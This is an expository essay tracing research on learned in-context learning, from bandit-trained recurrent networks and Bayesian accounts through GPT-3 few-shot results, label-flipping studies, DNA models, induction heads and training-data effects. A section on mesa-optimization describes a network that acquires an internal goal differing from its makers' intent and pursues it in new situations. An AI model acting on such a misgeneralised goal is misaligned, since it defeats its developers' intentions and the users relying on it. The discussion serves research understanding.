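Matthew Botvinick, the senior author, described the discovery in an interview, and in 2020 Adam Scholl summarized it in a forum post that many people in AI safety read. By their account, the researchers trained a network with memory on a series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm emerged on its own, although they had not been trying to build a system that learns to learn. Botvinick concluded that memory, reinforcement learning and related tasks were enough to produce it. Scholl found this alarming because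 it suggested that a training process could create another learner inside a system without anyone intending it.

The three conditions do not guarantee success, so "sufficient" is too strong a word if it implies a guarantee. Even with all three in place, 36 networks failed to master the Harlow task. The tasks also have to call for different strategies, which Duan and colleagues state explicitly as the condition under which a network has to adapt. If arm A were the good arm in every training game, the best network would always pull A and would not need its memory.

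Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection to the post. The player in a bandit game cannot see which arm is good and has to infer it from past results. By elementary theory, a good policy has to depend on the history of observations when part of the situation is hidden. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so anyone who worked out the best way to play would have predicted the result. Shah accepted that the result could be called a learned learning algorithm, but he objected to people changing their minds about AI because of it, and compared it to a network that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is.

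The arithmetic of the 90/10 game supports him, because the strategy follows from assuming only that training raises the reward and that the network can use its history.

Some readers replied that the researchers themselves had been surprised, although several had long records in machine learning. Shah could not explain this, beyond noting that the 2018 paper was written for neuroscientists. The researchers' surprise doesn't affect the derivation. Another reply was that reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy. Shah agreed that it often needs a lot of tuning, but said he would have been more surprised if it had failed on something as easy as a bandit. This seems right for bandits, but success was harder to take for granted on the Harlow task, where most networks failed.

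A third reply was that specialists might already have known the result, but it could still give everyone else good reason to update their beliefs. Shah accepted this too, though he thought it reflected badly on a forum about AI safety. By then the disagreement was mostly about what readers should already have known. Someone who had assumed that a network stops learning when its weights freeze could have learned otherwise from either the experiments or the theory.

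### Learning as approximate Bayesian inference

The theory says more than that a good policy will depend on history. It also identifies the best possible way to depend on it. Ortega and colleagues derive this for prediction. Suppose that each training episode comes from a task θ, drawn with probability P(θ), which produces a sequence of observations τ. Averaged over all tasks, a sequence turns up with probability

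P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

With the penalty that trained the coin network, the average is lowest when the network's probabilities are exactly these. And a predictor with these probabilities has to adapt, because its forecast for the next observation x after a given past is

P(x | past) = Σ P(θ | past) P(x | θ, past)

This is the average of what each possible task would predict, weighted by how probable that task is given the past. The weights change with every observation, as they did when one win raised the probability that arm A was the better arm from 0.5 to 0.9. The network doesn't have to compute the weights separately because the training sequences already follow these proportions, as the 1,000 games did. Ortega and colleagues describe the network's memory as tracking sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the past that matters for the task, such as the tally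 in the 90/10 game.

The same idea applies to choosing actions, which is harder than predicting. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if training has fully converged, the procedure inside a network trained by the *RL²* method mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward given the range of tasks.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) splits that condition into two requirements. Some setting of the network's weights must represent the ideal solution, and training must find it. The paper proves that a network without memory cannot meet the first requirement, but warns that it is far from clear whether real networks with memory meet either.

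Duan and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to train a network that scored 438.9 in the game with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where the Gittins index scored 463.7. When they instead trained the same kind of network to copy the moves of the Gittins index, it played as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. For games that large, "any good policy will do this" is a poor guide to what a particular training run produces.

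The Bayesian account holds up well on smaller problems. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a number of prediction and bandit tasks. The trained networks behaved like the ideal Bayesian solutions, and the internal states of each system could be used to simulate the other approximately. Neil Rabinowitz's *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* adds evidence for the account by showing that the inner loop of a meta-trained network learns nearly all the parts of a problem at once, as ideal Bayesian inference would, whereas an ordinary network in training learns them one after another.

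In the discussion of Scholl's post, defenders of the original result used this work to answer a commenter who had suggested that the networks might be following a crude rule, such as repeating whatever won last. That rule would earn about 7.9 in the ten-pull game and need hardly any memory, whereas the networks appear to keep the statistics that the best strategy requires. This answers the commenter but not Shah, who said one should expect the networks to come close to the theoretical optimum.

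### Whether there was an optimizer inside

Scholl's readers cared about these experiments because of the idea of learned optimization, or mesa-optimization. The worry is that training might produce a network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score best by some internal standard. Training selects the network for its behavior in training, so this standard could differ from the one its makers intended, and the network might then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, had mentioned the 2016 experiments as some of the closest existing examples.

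A network can play the 90/10 game perfectly by keeping a tally and checking whether it is above zero, without comparing plans or representing a goal. Another network could make exactly the same moves by working out the expected reward of each arm and choosing the larger. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results were no evidence about which kind of process was inside the trained network. The attraction of seeing it as an optimizer is that reinforcement learning is one, and it had produced something that increased the reward it earned over the course of an episode.

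Wang and colleagues used the two-step task, a standard test in neuroscience, to get closer to an answer. In their version, the player chooses between two moves, A and B. Move A leads to room X 80% of the time and to room Y otherwise, and move B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and occasionally they swap. Suppose the player chooses A, ends up in the less likely room, Y, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever led to a reward, will choose A again. A model-based learner, which uses knowledge of how the game works, will choose B because it usually leads to Y.

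The frozen network behaved like the model-based player, even though the method that trained it was model-free. But in 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that their network wasn't planning. A model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably, for instance by treating "Y has just given a reward" as a situation in which the second move tends to win.

The 2018 paper has stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues examined how choices depended on the previous five trials and found a pattern that they say rules out a model-free alternative. They also compared the network's prediction errors, the gaps between the reward it expected and what it got, with those of two reference programs. The network's errors closely followed those of the model-based program (r² = 0.89) and had practically no relation to whatever was distinctive about the model-free one. But the model-based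 program's expectations come from the same formula as the worked example, the probability that a room is the good one times 0.9, plus the probability that it isn't times 0.1. A network can produce that number from a running estimate without simulating future moves. The results show that the network uses the structure of the game, but not that it searches.

Scholl replied that he found it hard to imagine how the maze network in *RL²* could reliably find its target without something that deserved to be called search. This confuses searching a maze by moving through it with searching through possible plans before moving. A network could do the first by following learned habits of exploration and remembering where it had been. Scholl also leaned towards using "search" very broadly, and Shah answered that any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning would then be a learned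 optimizer by definition. In that case, no experiment could make the idea more or less likely.

Mikulik and colleagues' structural comparison of the network's internals with an ideal Bayesian player doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the two track the same information, but an ideal player can play a simple bandit game just by keeping a tally of results.

### Designed training, undesigned rule

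Like the coin network's counting, the tally, or whatever the networks use in its place, is emergent in the loose sense but not in the strict one. Wang and colleagues say that it "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered", but both groups designed their training to reward adaptation. Of the four routes, this is the one the coin network took, and later projects followed it on a far larger scale. Duan and colleagues say that they treat the agent's learning process as the objective for training to improve. Wang and colleagues open their paper with the slow learning of existing systems as the problem to solve. They present their method as an extension of work from 2001 by Sepp Hochreiter and others, who had trained recurrent networks on related tasks while feeding in the correct answer to the previous step.

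Scholl's account of how the work began could still be right. Botvinick's group may have stumbled on the effect first and designed the published experiments afterwards. If so, the original discovery is an example of the route in which adaptation merely happens to help, but the published experiments, which anyone can check, are not.

The 2016 paper discusses one result that comes closer to fast learning emerging without being designed in. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues had trained networks to find a goal in a maze whose layout stayed the same while the goal moved between episodes. Their networks took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time in an episode and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory did not improve. Mirowski and colleagues were studying navigation and had not described this as learning to learn. Wang and colleagues did, and argued that any network with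 memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, is almost certain to learn this way to some degree. The best of Mirowski's networks received its last action and reward as inputs, so its design was partly responsible for the effect, even though that was not its purpose.

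## GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

Mirowski's maze networks picked up fast learning as a by-product, but they trained on one kind of task, repeated with variations. A language model instead trains on an enormous mixture of web pages, books and articles, and training adjusts its weights only to improve its predictions of what comes next. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, did better on many tasks when its input included a few worked examples. GPT-3 became the main historical evidence that fast learning can come from scale.

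In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights. They mostly kept the approach used for GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, but with larger networks, more text from a wider variety of sources, and longer training.

### Asking with and without examples

At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put the task into the prompt. One of their tests uses words with rotated letters, and a prompt for it might look like this:

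```
Put the letters back in order to make a word.
ridgeb = bridge
dowwin = window
lyinevitab =
```

The model has to continue the text, and the right continuation is "inevitably". This is a few-shot prompt because it includes two solved lines. A prompt with one solved line would be one-shot, and a prompt with only the instruction would be zero-shot. GPT-3 could read about 2,000 word fragments at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. The examples affect only the model's activations, so it keeps nothing from them once the prompt is gone.

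Brown and colleagues already described this as meta-learning. In their account, training on text is the outer loop, and the inner loop, which they call "in-context learning", runs while the model reads a prompt. They pointed out that a single stretch of ordinary text, such as a vocabulary list, sometimes repeats the same small task. This is comparable to a run of tosses from one coin in a mixed record.

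### What the examples added

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models, with no examples and with many. The few-shot prompts contained 100 examples for the rotated letters, 50 for the addition and 20 for the analogies, which are multiple-choice questions from an American college entrance exam.

| Weights in the model | Rotated letters: none / many | Two-digit addition: none / many | Analogies: none / many |
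|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.6 / 4.6 | 0.7 / 2.0 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.0 / 14.5 | 0.9 / 4.5 | 44.1 / 40.6 |
| 13 billion | 2.6 / 27.7 | 15.4 / 55.5 | 52.7 / 53.5 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 / 37.9 | 76.9 / 100 | 53.7 / 65.2 |

On the rotated letters, the benefit of examples grew from 4 percentage points in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. On the analogies, examples made the small models slightly worse and helped only the largest, which beat the 57% average of college applicants. The benefit for addition shrank in the largest model because it could already do most of the sums without examples. Average few-shot scores across 42 tests rose faster with model size than average zero-shot scores, though Brown and colleagues warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

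Some of the growth may come from the scoring. The addition test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. A model that gets each of three digits right half the time gets the whole sum right about one time in eight, and at 90% per digit it succeeds 73% of the time. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. This matters for claims that an ability appears abruptly at a certain model size, but it doesn't explain why examples help at all.

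GPT-3 could also use invented words. The researchers told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it wrote a sentence in which "we screeghed at each other for several minutes". The spelling is odd, but GPT-3 had put an English past-tense ending on a verb it had just been given. The demonstration used only a handful of words, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

GPT-3 learned quickly if we count only the examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an older model. But Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had been trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. Like the coin network, it can adapt from a few examples because of the extensive training that came before.

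Examples did not help on every task. Even with many of them, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It also got fewer than 1 in 200 right when reversing the letters of a word, even after 100 examples such as "stcejbo = objects", although most people would see the rule after two or three. GPT-3 reads text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, so it may have had trouble manipulating single letters. A low score therefore does not show whether the model missed the rule or found it but could not carry it out.

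### The scaling hypothesis

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used it to argue for the strong form of the scaling hypothesis in an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size and suits many kinds of data, Branwen argued, they can simply train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behavior will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt was a leading example.

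The vocabulary list shows why this might work. A small network can greatly improve its predictions by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. A larger network that has learned these still makes errors when the next word depends on something specific to the text, such as the rule behind a list. To reduce those errors, it has to work out the rule while reading.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how large a network has to be for a given ability, so a supporter can respond to almost any failure by calling for a larger network. Brown and colleagues were more cautious than Branwen. They thought scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits and need help from other methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on images.

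GPT-3 is also a less pure case of emergence than it first seems. Its developers had seen weak in-context learning in GPT-2, suspected that it would improve with size, and trained a much larger model to test this. By the strict standard, GPT-3's size was partly a design choice. But the ability itself came from predicting ordinary text. The developers did not arrange that text into episodes or reward adaptation separately, as the bandit researchers did.

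Later commercial models are harder to classify because their makers know how valuable the ability is and may have trained for it on purpose. Yao and colleagues think that being able to program a model at the time of use is a major reason such systems have been widely adopted.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

The main objection to calling this learning is that the examples may only indicate which previously learned task the user wants. GPT-3 learned some French during training, so if a prompt lists 20 English sentences with French translations, the examples show that the user wants a translation rather than teaching the model French.

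Brown and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They chose the word "meta-learning" to cover both recognizing a task seen in training and learning a skill from scratch, and they described a spectrum between the two. Translation clearly belonged near the recognition end. They placed tasks with invented words or scrambled letters near the other end, because GPT-3 could rarely unscramble words without examples and such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in its training text.

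A low zero-shot score may only mean that the instruction was unclear, which weakens that inference. A search of the training text for items from the scrambling tests found mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", which suggests that GPT-3 had not memorized the answers. The training text may still have included word puzzles in other forms.

The effect of adding examples gives more evidence on whether GPT-3 was learning tasks or recognizing them. For two-digit addition, the model with 13 billion weights scored 15.4% with no examples, 73% with one and only 55.5% with 50. One example apparently made the task clear, and the rest made the model less accurate. This fits recognition, because one sum isn't enough to learn addition from. With rotated letters, the largest model scored 3.7% with no examples, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with 100. The first example again helped a lot,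 but here the other 99 added about 16 points more. Recognition could explain this too, if GPT-3 needed many examples to identify the task reliably, but learning is a more natural explanation here than it was for addition.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained how recognition could arise from prediction. They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what comes next, so a good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt made of examples is an unusual document, but the same inference applies to it. The ideal prediction is again the weighted average that Ortega and colleagues derived, with concepts in place of coins. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor will settle on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that the prompt distinguishes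 that concept well enough from the others. They then trained small networks on artificial text built from a few hidden concepts. The networks improved with more examples in the prompt, but failed when the examples came from a concept absent from training. This kind of recognition can therefore be fast but limited to a fixed set of tasks.

### Random labels and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues tested whether the answers in a prompt's examples need to be correct. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3, tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and replaced the correct labels in the prompt with random ones. Accuracy typically fell by no more than 5 percentage points, though it should have fallen much further if the models were learning the connection between reviews and labels from the examples. It mattered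 more that the examples showed which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer.

An ideal learner could also get this result, although many readers took it as strong evidence for recognition. To see how, suppose there are two possible tasks, the ordinary one and a reversed one in which good reviews get the label "negative". Before any examples, a model assigns odds of a million to one in favor of the ordinary task. Under either task, 90% of labels follow the rule and 10% are mistakes. Each ordinary label then multiplies the odds in favor of the ordinary task by 9, and each reversed label divides them by 9.

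With 16 random labels, about eight support each interpretation of the task, so they cancel out. The ordinary interpretation is still a million times more likely than the other, so the model labels the next review correctly. The model might also assign some probability to the labels being random, but that gives it no reason to prefer either answer. A model can therefore take every label into account and still do well when the labels are random.

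Reversing every label is a better test. By the same arithmetic, seven reversed labels multiply the odds in favor of the reversed task by 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. That outweighs the million-to-one preference, so the model should start giving reversed answers.

Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), using several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels and kept giving the usual answers, while large ones followed the prompt. One large OpenAI model scored about 90% with normal labels and under 25% when all the labels were reversed. The researchers still counted the usual answer as correct, and each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. A score that far below chance means that the model had adopted the reversed rule.

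Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". Nothing about these words indicates which one means "positive", so a model has to learn this from the examples. Larger models were again better at this. Further training to follow instructions improved this skill, but it increased the models' reliance on what they had learned earlier even more.

These results suggest that large models do some modest learning from the prompt. A model that calls good reviews "foo" could already tell good reviews from bad ones, and learned only new names for the two kinds. Jane Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning on classification tasks in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). They defined task learning as picking up a new connection between inputs and labels. Task recognition worked even in small models and did not improve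 with model size or more examples, while task learning improved with both. The random-label and reversed-label results therefore need not conflict, because the same model can have both abilities and the test determines which one shows.

*ICL Ciphers*, a 2025 study by Zhouxiang Fang and colleagues, replaced some of the words in a prompt with unrelated words. In one version the substitutions followed a fixed, reversible code, and in the other they could not be undone. Both versions look like nonsense, but only the first contains a code that a reader could work out from the examples. Across four datasets and six models, the models did slightly but consistently better with the reversible code, so they were learning some of it while still depending heavily on the words they could recognize.

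### In-context learning in models of DNA

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained on human language, which is full of lists, analogies and explanations. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can learn from examples in the prompt without being trained on language. They tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, which are written with only four letters (A, C, G and T).

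The researchers needed tasks that both DNA models and language models could attempt, so they used rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. A rule might reverse the string, flip every bit, or move every bit one place to the right. They built 100 rules from 30 basic operations, with each rule using either one operation or two in a row.

For each question they picked letters at random to stand for 0 and 1. If A is 0 and C is 1, the string 01010000 becomes ACACAAAA. Under the reversing rule, the model would see

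ACACAAAAAAAACACA

followed by a third letter as a separator and then the next example. No arrow or space marks where the input ends and the output begins. For comparison, the researchers gave the same problems to Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with random digits in place of the DNA letters. They used versions of Qwen3 without any instruction training. The largest Evo2 and Qwen3 models in the comparison had used roughly similar amounts of computing power in training.

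The Qwen3 and Evo2 models both improved as the number of examples rose from 1 to 128. Each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points of accuracy, although the smaller Qwen3 models had some dips. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got over 40% of the answers right and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%. Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more examples. Increasing model size helped less consistently than adding examples. Qwen3 improved up to its largest version, but Evo2 improved between 1 billion and 7 billion weights and hardly at all between 7 billion and 40 billion.

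Guessing the most common output is a weak baseline. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a prompt with 128 examples shows half of them. A model could find an example that differs from the question in one bit and copy its output. If the rule depends on only one bit, this will be right at least seven times out of eight. Copying becomes less accurate as the rule depends on more bits, and both families of models also became less accurate. Some of their success may therefore come from matching similar cases, much like Chollet's table of stored game situations.

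The rule that repeats the input provides a check, because copying the output of a different string always gives the wrong answer. Breslow and colleagues asked eight questions per rule at each number of examples. The largest Evo2 model got five right (62.5%) on this rule, and five on the rule that flips every bit. The sample is small, but random guessing would succeed only once in 256 tries, so Evo2 had evidently learned more than which examples resembled each other.

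The largest Qwen3 model repeated the input correctly only once in eight tries and never flipped every bit, but it did better than Evo2 at rules that depend on counting the ones and zeros. Breslow and colleagues do not conclude that Evo2 is the better learner. The format may have suited Evo2, since DNA consists of long sequences of the same few letters. Qwen3 easily learned to repeat the input when they separated the examples with arrows and line breaks, and its scores rose sharply when they wrote the strings with ordinary 0s and 1s.

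Breslow and colleagues treat that rise as a nuisance, since Qwen3's training data included strings of bits. The rise is also good evidence in the dispute about recognition. The rule was the same in every version, but Qwen3, a language model from 2025, learned it easily in a familiar format and barely at all in an unfamiliar one. A high few-shot score on a familiar-looking task may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model can learn an unfamiliar one. This is consistent with the very poor scores of early language models on Chollet's ARC puzzles.

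Evo2 comes closer to strict emergence than GPT-3 does. Its developers wanted a model of genomes and had no apparent reason to want one that works out rules for strings of bits. Other DNA models had shown similar abilities, but only after training on prompts that contained examples, so they belong in the same category as the coin and bandit networks. Evo2's accuracy is modest, and Breslow and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that in-context learning doesn't require human language, but not that any large body of data would produce it. DNA, like language, has repeats and recurring patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that in-context learning may arise from features the two share.

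## Small transformers: what the learning consists of and when it appears

Breslow and colleagues could not tell which features of DNA had led Evo2 to learn from examples. To find out, they would have had to retrain a very large model many times, changing one feature of the data each time. This is feasible with small networks, and researchers can also examine how the trained networks work internally.

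Nearly all of these experiments use the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. The recurrent networks in the bandit experiments had to fit the past into one running memory, whereas a transformer keeps separate activations for every token in its input. A token is a word, a word fragment or some other item. Components called attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head scores every position up to and including that one, then copies in a mixture of their information, weighted toward the positions with higher scores. The heads are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below.

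### Copying what came next last time

Suppose the input contains A followed by B, and A appears again later. B is then a sensible guess for the next token, but a single attention head can't easily make that guess. From the second A, the head can find the first A, but it can only copy "A" from there. Nothing at B's position shows that B came after A.

Two heads in different layers can do it together:

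1. In a lower layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. B's position now holds both "B" and "comes after A".
2. In a higher layer, an "induction head" at the second A gives its highest score to any position that holds "comes after A", which is B's position.
3. The induction head copies "B" from there, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

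Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied this circuit in 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It works for any A and B, so it can handle a name that never appeared in training. It can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once a model had induction heads, it became much better at completing "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting that first "Mrs Potter".

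The same idea extends to sequences that do not always continue in the same way. If A has appeared four times, followed three times by B and once by C, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the four continuations gives B three quarters of the weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep-learning theory, reports that transformers can learn this kind of estimate from sequences in which each item depends only on the one before:

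P(B after A) ≈ (times B followed A in the input) / (times A appeared in the input)

This is close to what the coin network did when it counted heads and tails.

Most few-shot prompts require more than literal copying, because the new question differs from the examples. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a model with 13 billion weights that match similar items as well as identical ones. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on made-up lines that followed one of four templates, each with its own number. When it reached "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which had the same template, rather than to "grey bird", which shared a word. Across similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These heads also copied random sequences, so they met the researchers' definition of an induction head. But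 the researchers picked out these few striking cases by hand, so we can't tell from them how much of a large model's learning works this way.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference in loss was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. For the larger models, the whole change took place within perhaps the first 1–2% of training.

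Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer, which cannot build the circuit, never showed much improvement. The researchers then altered the design so that each position automatically carried some information about the token before it, which the previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. When the researchers removed induction heads from small trained models, in-context learning fell sharply, and in those made only of attention layers it almost disappeared.

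The evidence is weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models and relied mainly on the heads and the ability appearing together. Their measure also misses part of the ability, because the gap of 0.4 nats was about the same in models of very different sizes, while GPT-3's benefit from worked examples grew greatly with size on some tasks. They point out that the same gap is harder to achieve for a model whose early predictions are already good. Even so, the formation of induction heads alone can't explain why GPT-3's benefit grew with size.

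According to the abstract of *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, researchers knew little about how these heads form. One likely reason for the sudden change is that a head's parts are useless separately. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) use a simple mathematical model in which a circuit's strength is the product of the strengths of its parts. If a circuit has two parts, each at strength 0.1, raising one to 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the product. If the other part is already at 0.9, the same change adds 0.09. Training therefore progresses slowly until both parts are partly in place, and then speeds up.

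### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Transformers can learn some tasks from a prompt even when it doesn't contain the answer to copy. One such task is linear regression, which here means predicting a number y from an input x when y = wx and the weight w is unknown. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of x and y pairs, with a new w for each sequence. The trained networks predicted new values about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

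*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) examined how a network with frozen weights could do this. Both showed that a transformer can use its activations to carry out steps of gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks.

A single example is enough to see how. Suppose the prompt contains x = 2 and y = 6, so the true weight is 3. Ordinary gradient descent might start from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, one step changes the weight by the learning rate times the error times the input:

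new weight = 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 0) × 2 = 1.2

For a query of x = 1, the prediction is then 1.2. An attention head can get the same number without storing a weight anywhere. It scores the example by multiplying its input by the query, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. It then multiplies that score by the example's y and by a constant of 0.1:

prediction = 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order, so they give the same result for any query. With several examples, the head adds up their contributions, just as a gradient step does. To take another step, a layer also has to replace each y with the part not yet explained. Here that part is 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, and the next layer adds 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72, for a prediction of 1.92. Further layers bring the prediction closer to 3.

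This shows that learning during use can be a real optimization process, but there are good reasons to doubt that large language models work this way. The exact match requires linear attention, whereas ordinary attention rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. With only one example in view, an ordinary head that copied y would return 6 for every query. The networks in these papers had also trained only on regression problems laid out as examples, so the researchers designed the training to reward adaptation, as the bandit researchers did. And one gradient step from zero gives the same answer as adding up the known y values weighted by similarity, so the outputs alone can't show which description is better.

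Shen, Mishra and Khashabi raised several of these objections in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They also found that the order of the examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently, and that the two behave inconsistently in a real language model with 7 billion weights. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, summarize the earlier work as showing what transformers, sometimes simplified ones, can implement, and the claim about language models should go no further than that.

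### Data that allow memorizing as well

The regression networks had to adapt because every sequence had a new rule. Ordinary text doesn't force a model to adapt, since most words keep their usual meanings and a model can memorize them. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used an artificial task in which a network could also either memorize or adapt. The data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The network was given eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth.

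Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its weights. In many sequences it could also find the answer in the input, because the character it had to label appeared three times among the eight labelled drawings. Chan and colleagues call these sequences "bursty", after the way rare names in real text tend to appear several times in one passage and then not again for a long time. To test in-context learning, they used characters from outside the training set and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1, so memorized labels didn't help and guessing would be right half the time. They tested memory separately by leaving the character to be labelled out of the eight examples.

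In-context learning became stronger as the researchers increased the share of bursty sequences. It also became stronger as they raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. Memorization became weaker in each case. With more characters, each one appears less often, so the network has less chance to memorize its label. This explains only part of the effect, because a network trained on 1,600 characters memorized them more slowly than one trained on fewer, even when each character had appeared the same number of times.

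Chan and colleagues got similar results when a character could have several labels, like a word with several meanings, but kept the same label within a sequence. More surprisingly, in-context learning was stronger when the drawings of a character varied more, which made the task harder but made memorizing harder still.

Most of the trained networks either learned from the input or relied on memory. To get both in one network, the researchers made some characters much more common than others, using the rule

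frequency of the character ranked x ∝ 1 / x^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the network learned only from its input. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. The network then memorized the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from its input. Higher values weakened in-context learning, and at α = 3, three characters made up 97% of the data. Words in natural languages also follow this rule with α close to 1, which Chan and colleagues call a coincidence because the best value may depend on the details of training.

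Even with the right data, recurrent networks with the same number of layers and weights as the transformers never scored above chance on the in-context test, despite an extensive search for good settings. Recurrent networks can learn to adapt when nothing else earns a reward, as the bandit experiments show, but adapting was optional in Chan and colleagues' task, and only the transformers learned to do it.

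These results also bear on whether models merely recognize tasks from training. The transformers did almost as well on new characters as on familiar ones, so they weren't relying on what they had learned about specific characters. They had already learned the labels 0 and 1, and only had to match a drawing and copy its label. This is a simple form of learning, but it required information available only in the prompt.

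### How many tasks are enough

Chan and colleagues varied the number of characters, while Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks and found a fairly sharp threshold. Their paper, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression with eight inputs instead of one, some random noise, and up to 16 examples in a sequence. Every training sequence used a rule from a fixed list, and the researchers varied the number of tasks by changing the length of the list.

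An ideal predictor for the rules on the list behaves very differently from one for all possible rules. Suppose the example is again x = 2 and y = 6, and the list contains only y = x and y = 4x. Of these two rules, y = 4x misses by less, so with little noise a memorizing predictor favors it and predicts 4 for a query of 1. More examples of the true rule, y = 3x, increase the probability it gives to the wrong rule, y = 4x. A generalizing predictor allows any weight, though it initially gives weights near zero a higher probability. With the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, it predicts about 2.8 after one example and gets closer to 3 with more.

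With up to about 64 rules on the list, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. It did as well as possible on the rules it had trained on and badly on new ones. As the list grew, its performance on new rules improved and eventually came close to the ideal.

The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training on the same list made the network more like the memorizing predictor if the list was shorter than this, and better at rules not on the list if it was longer. A standard run trained the network on 128 million sequences, so at the threshold each rule had appeared thousands of times, and the network could in principle have learned the list.

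Rohin Shah argued about the bandit networks that training tends to find good policies. That argument would have led to the wrong prediction in this experiment, where the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse than that predictor on its training tasks and much better on new ones. The theoretical optimum is therefore not enough to predict what a network will learn, which also depends on how simple each solution is and how easy it is to find.

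Adding layers or widening the network raised the number of rules it needed before it generalized. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights during training, lowered that number considerably.

### The ability can fade

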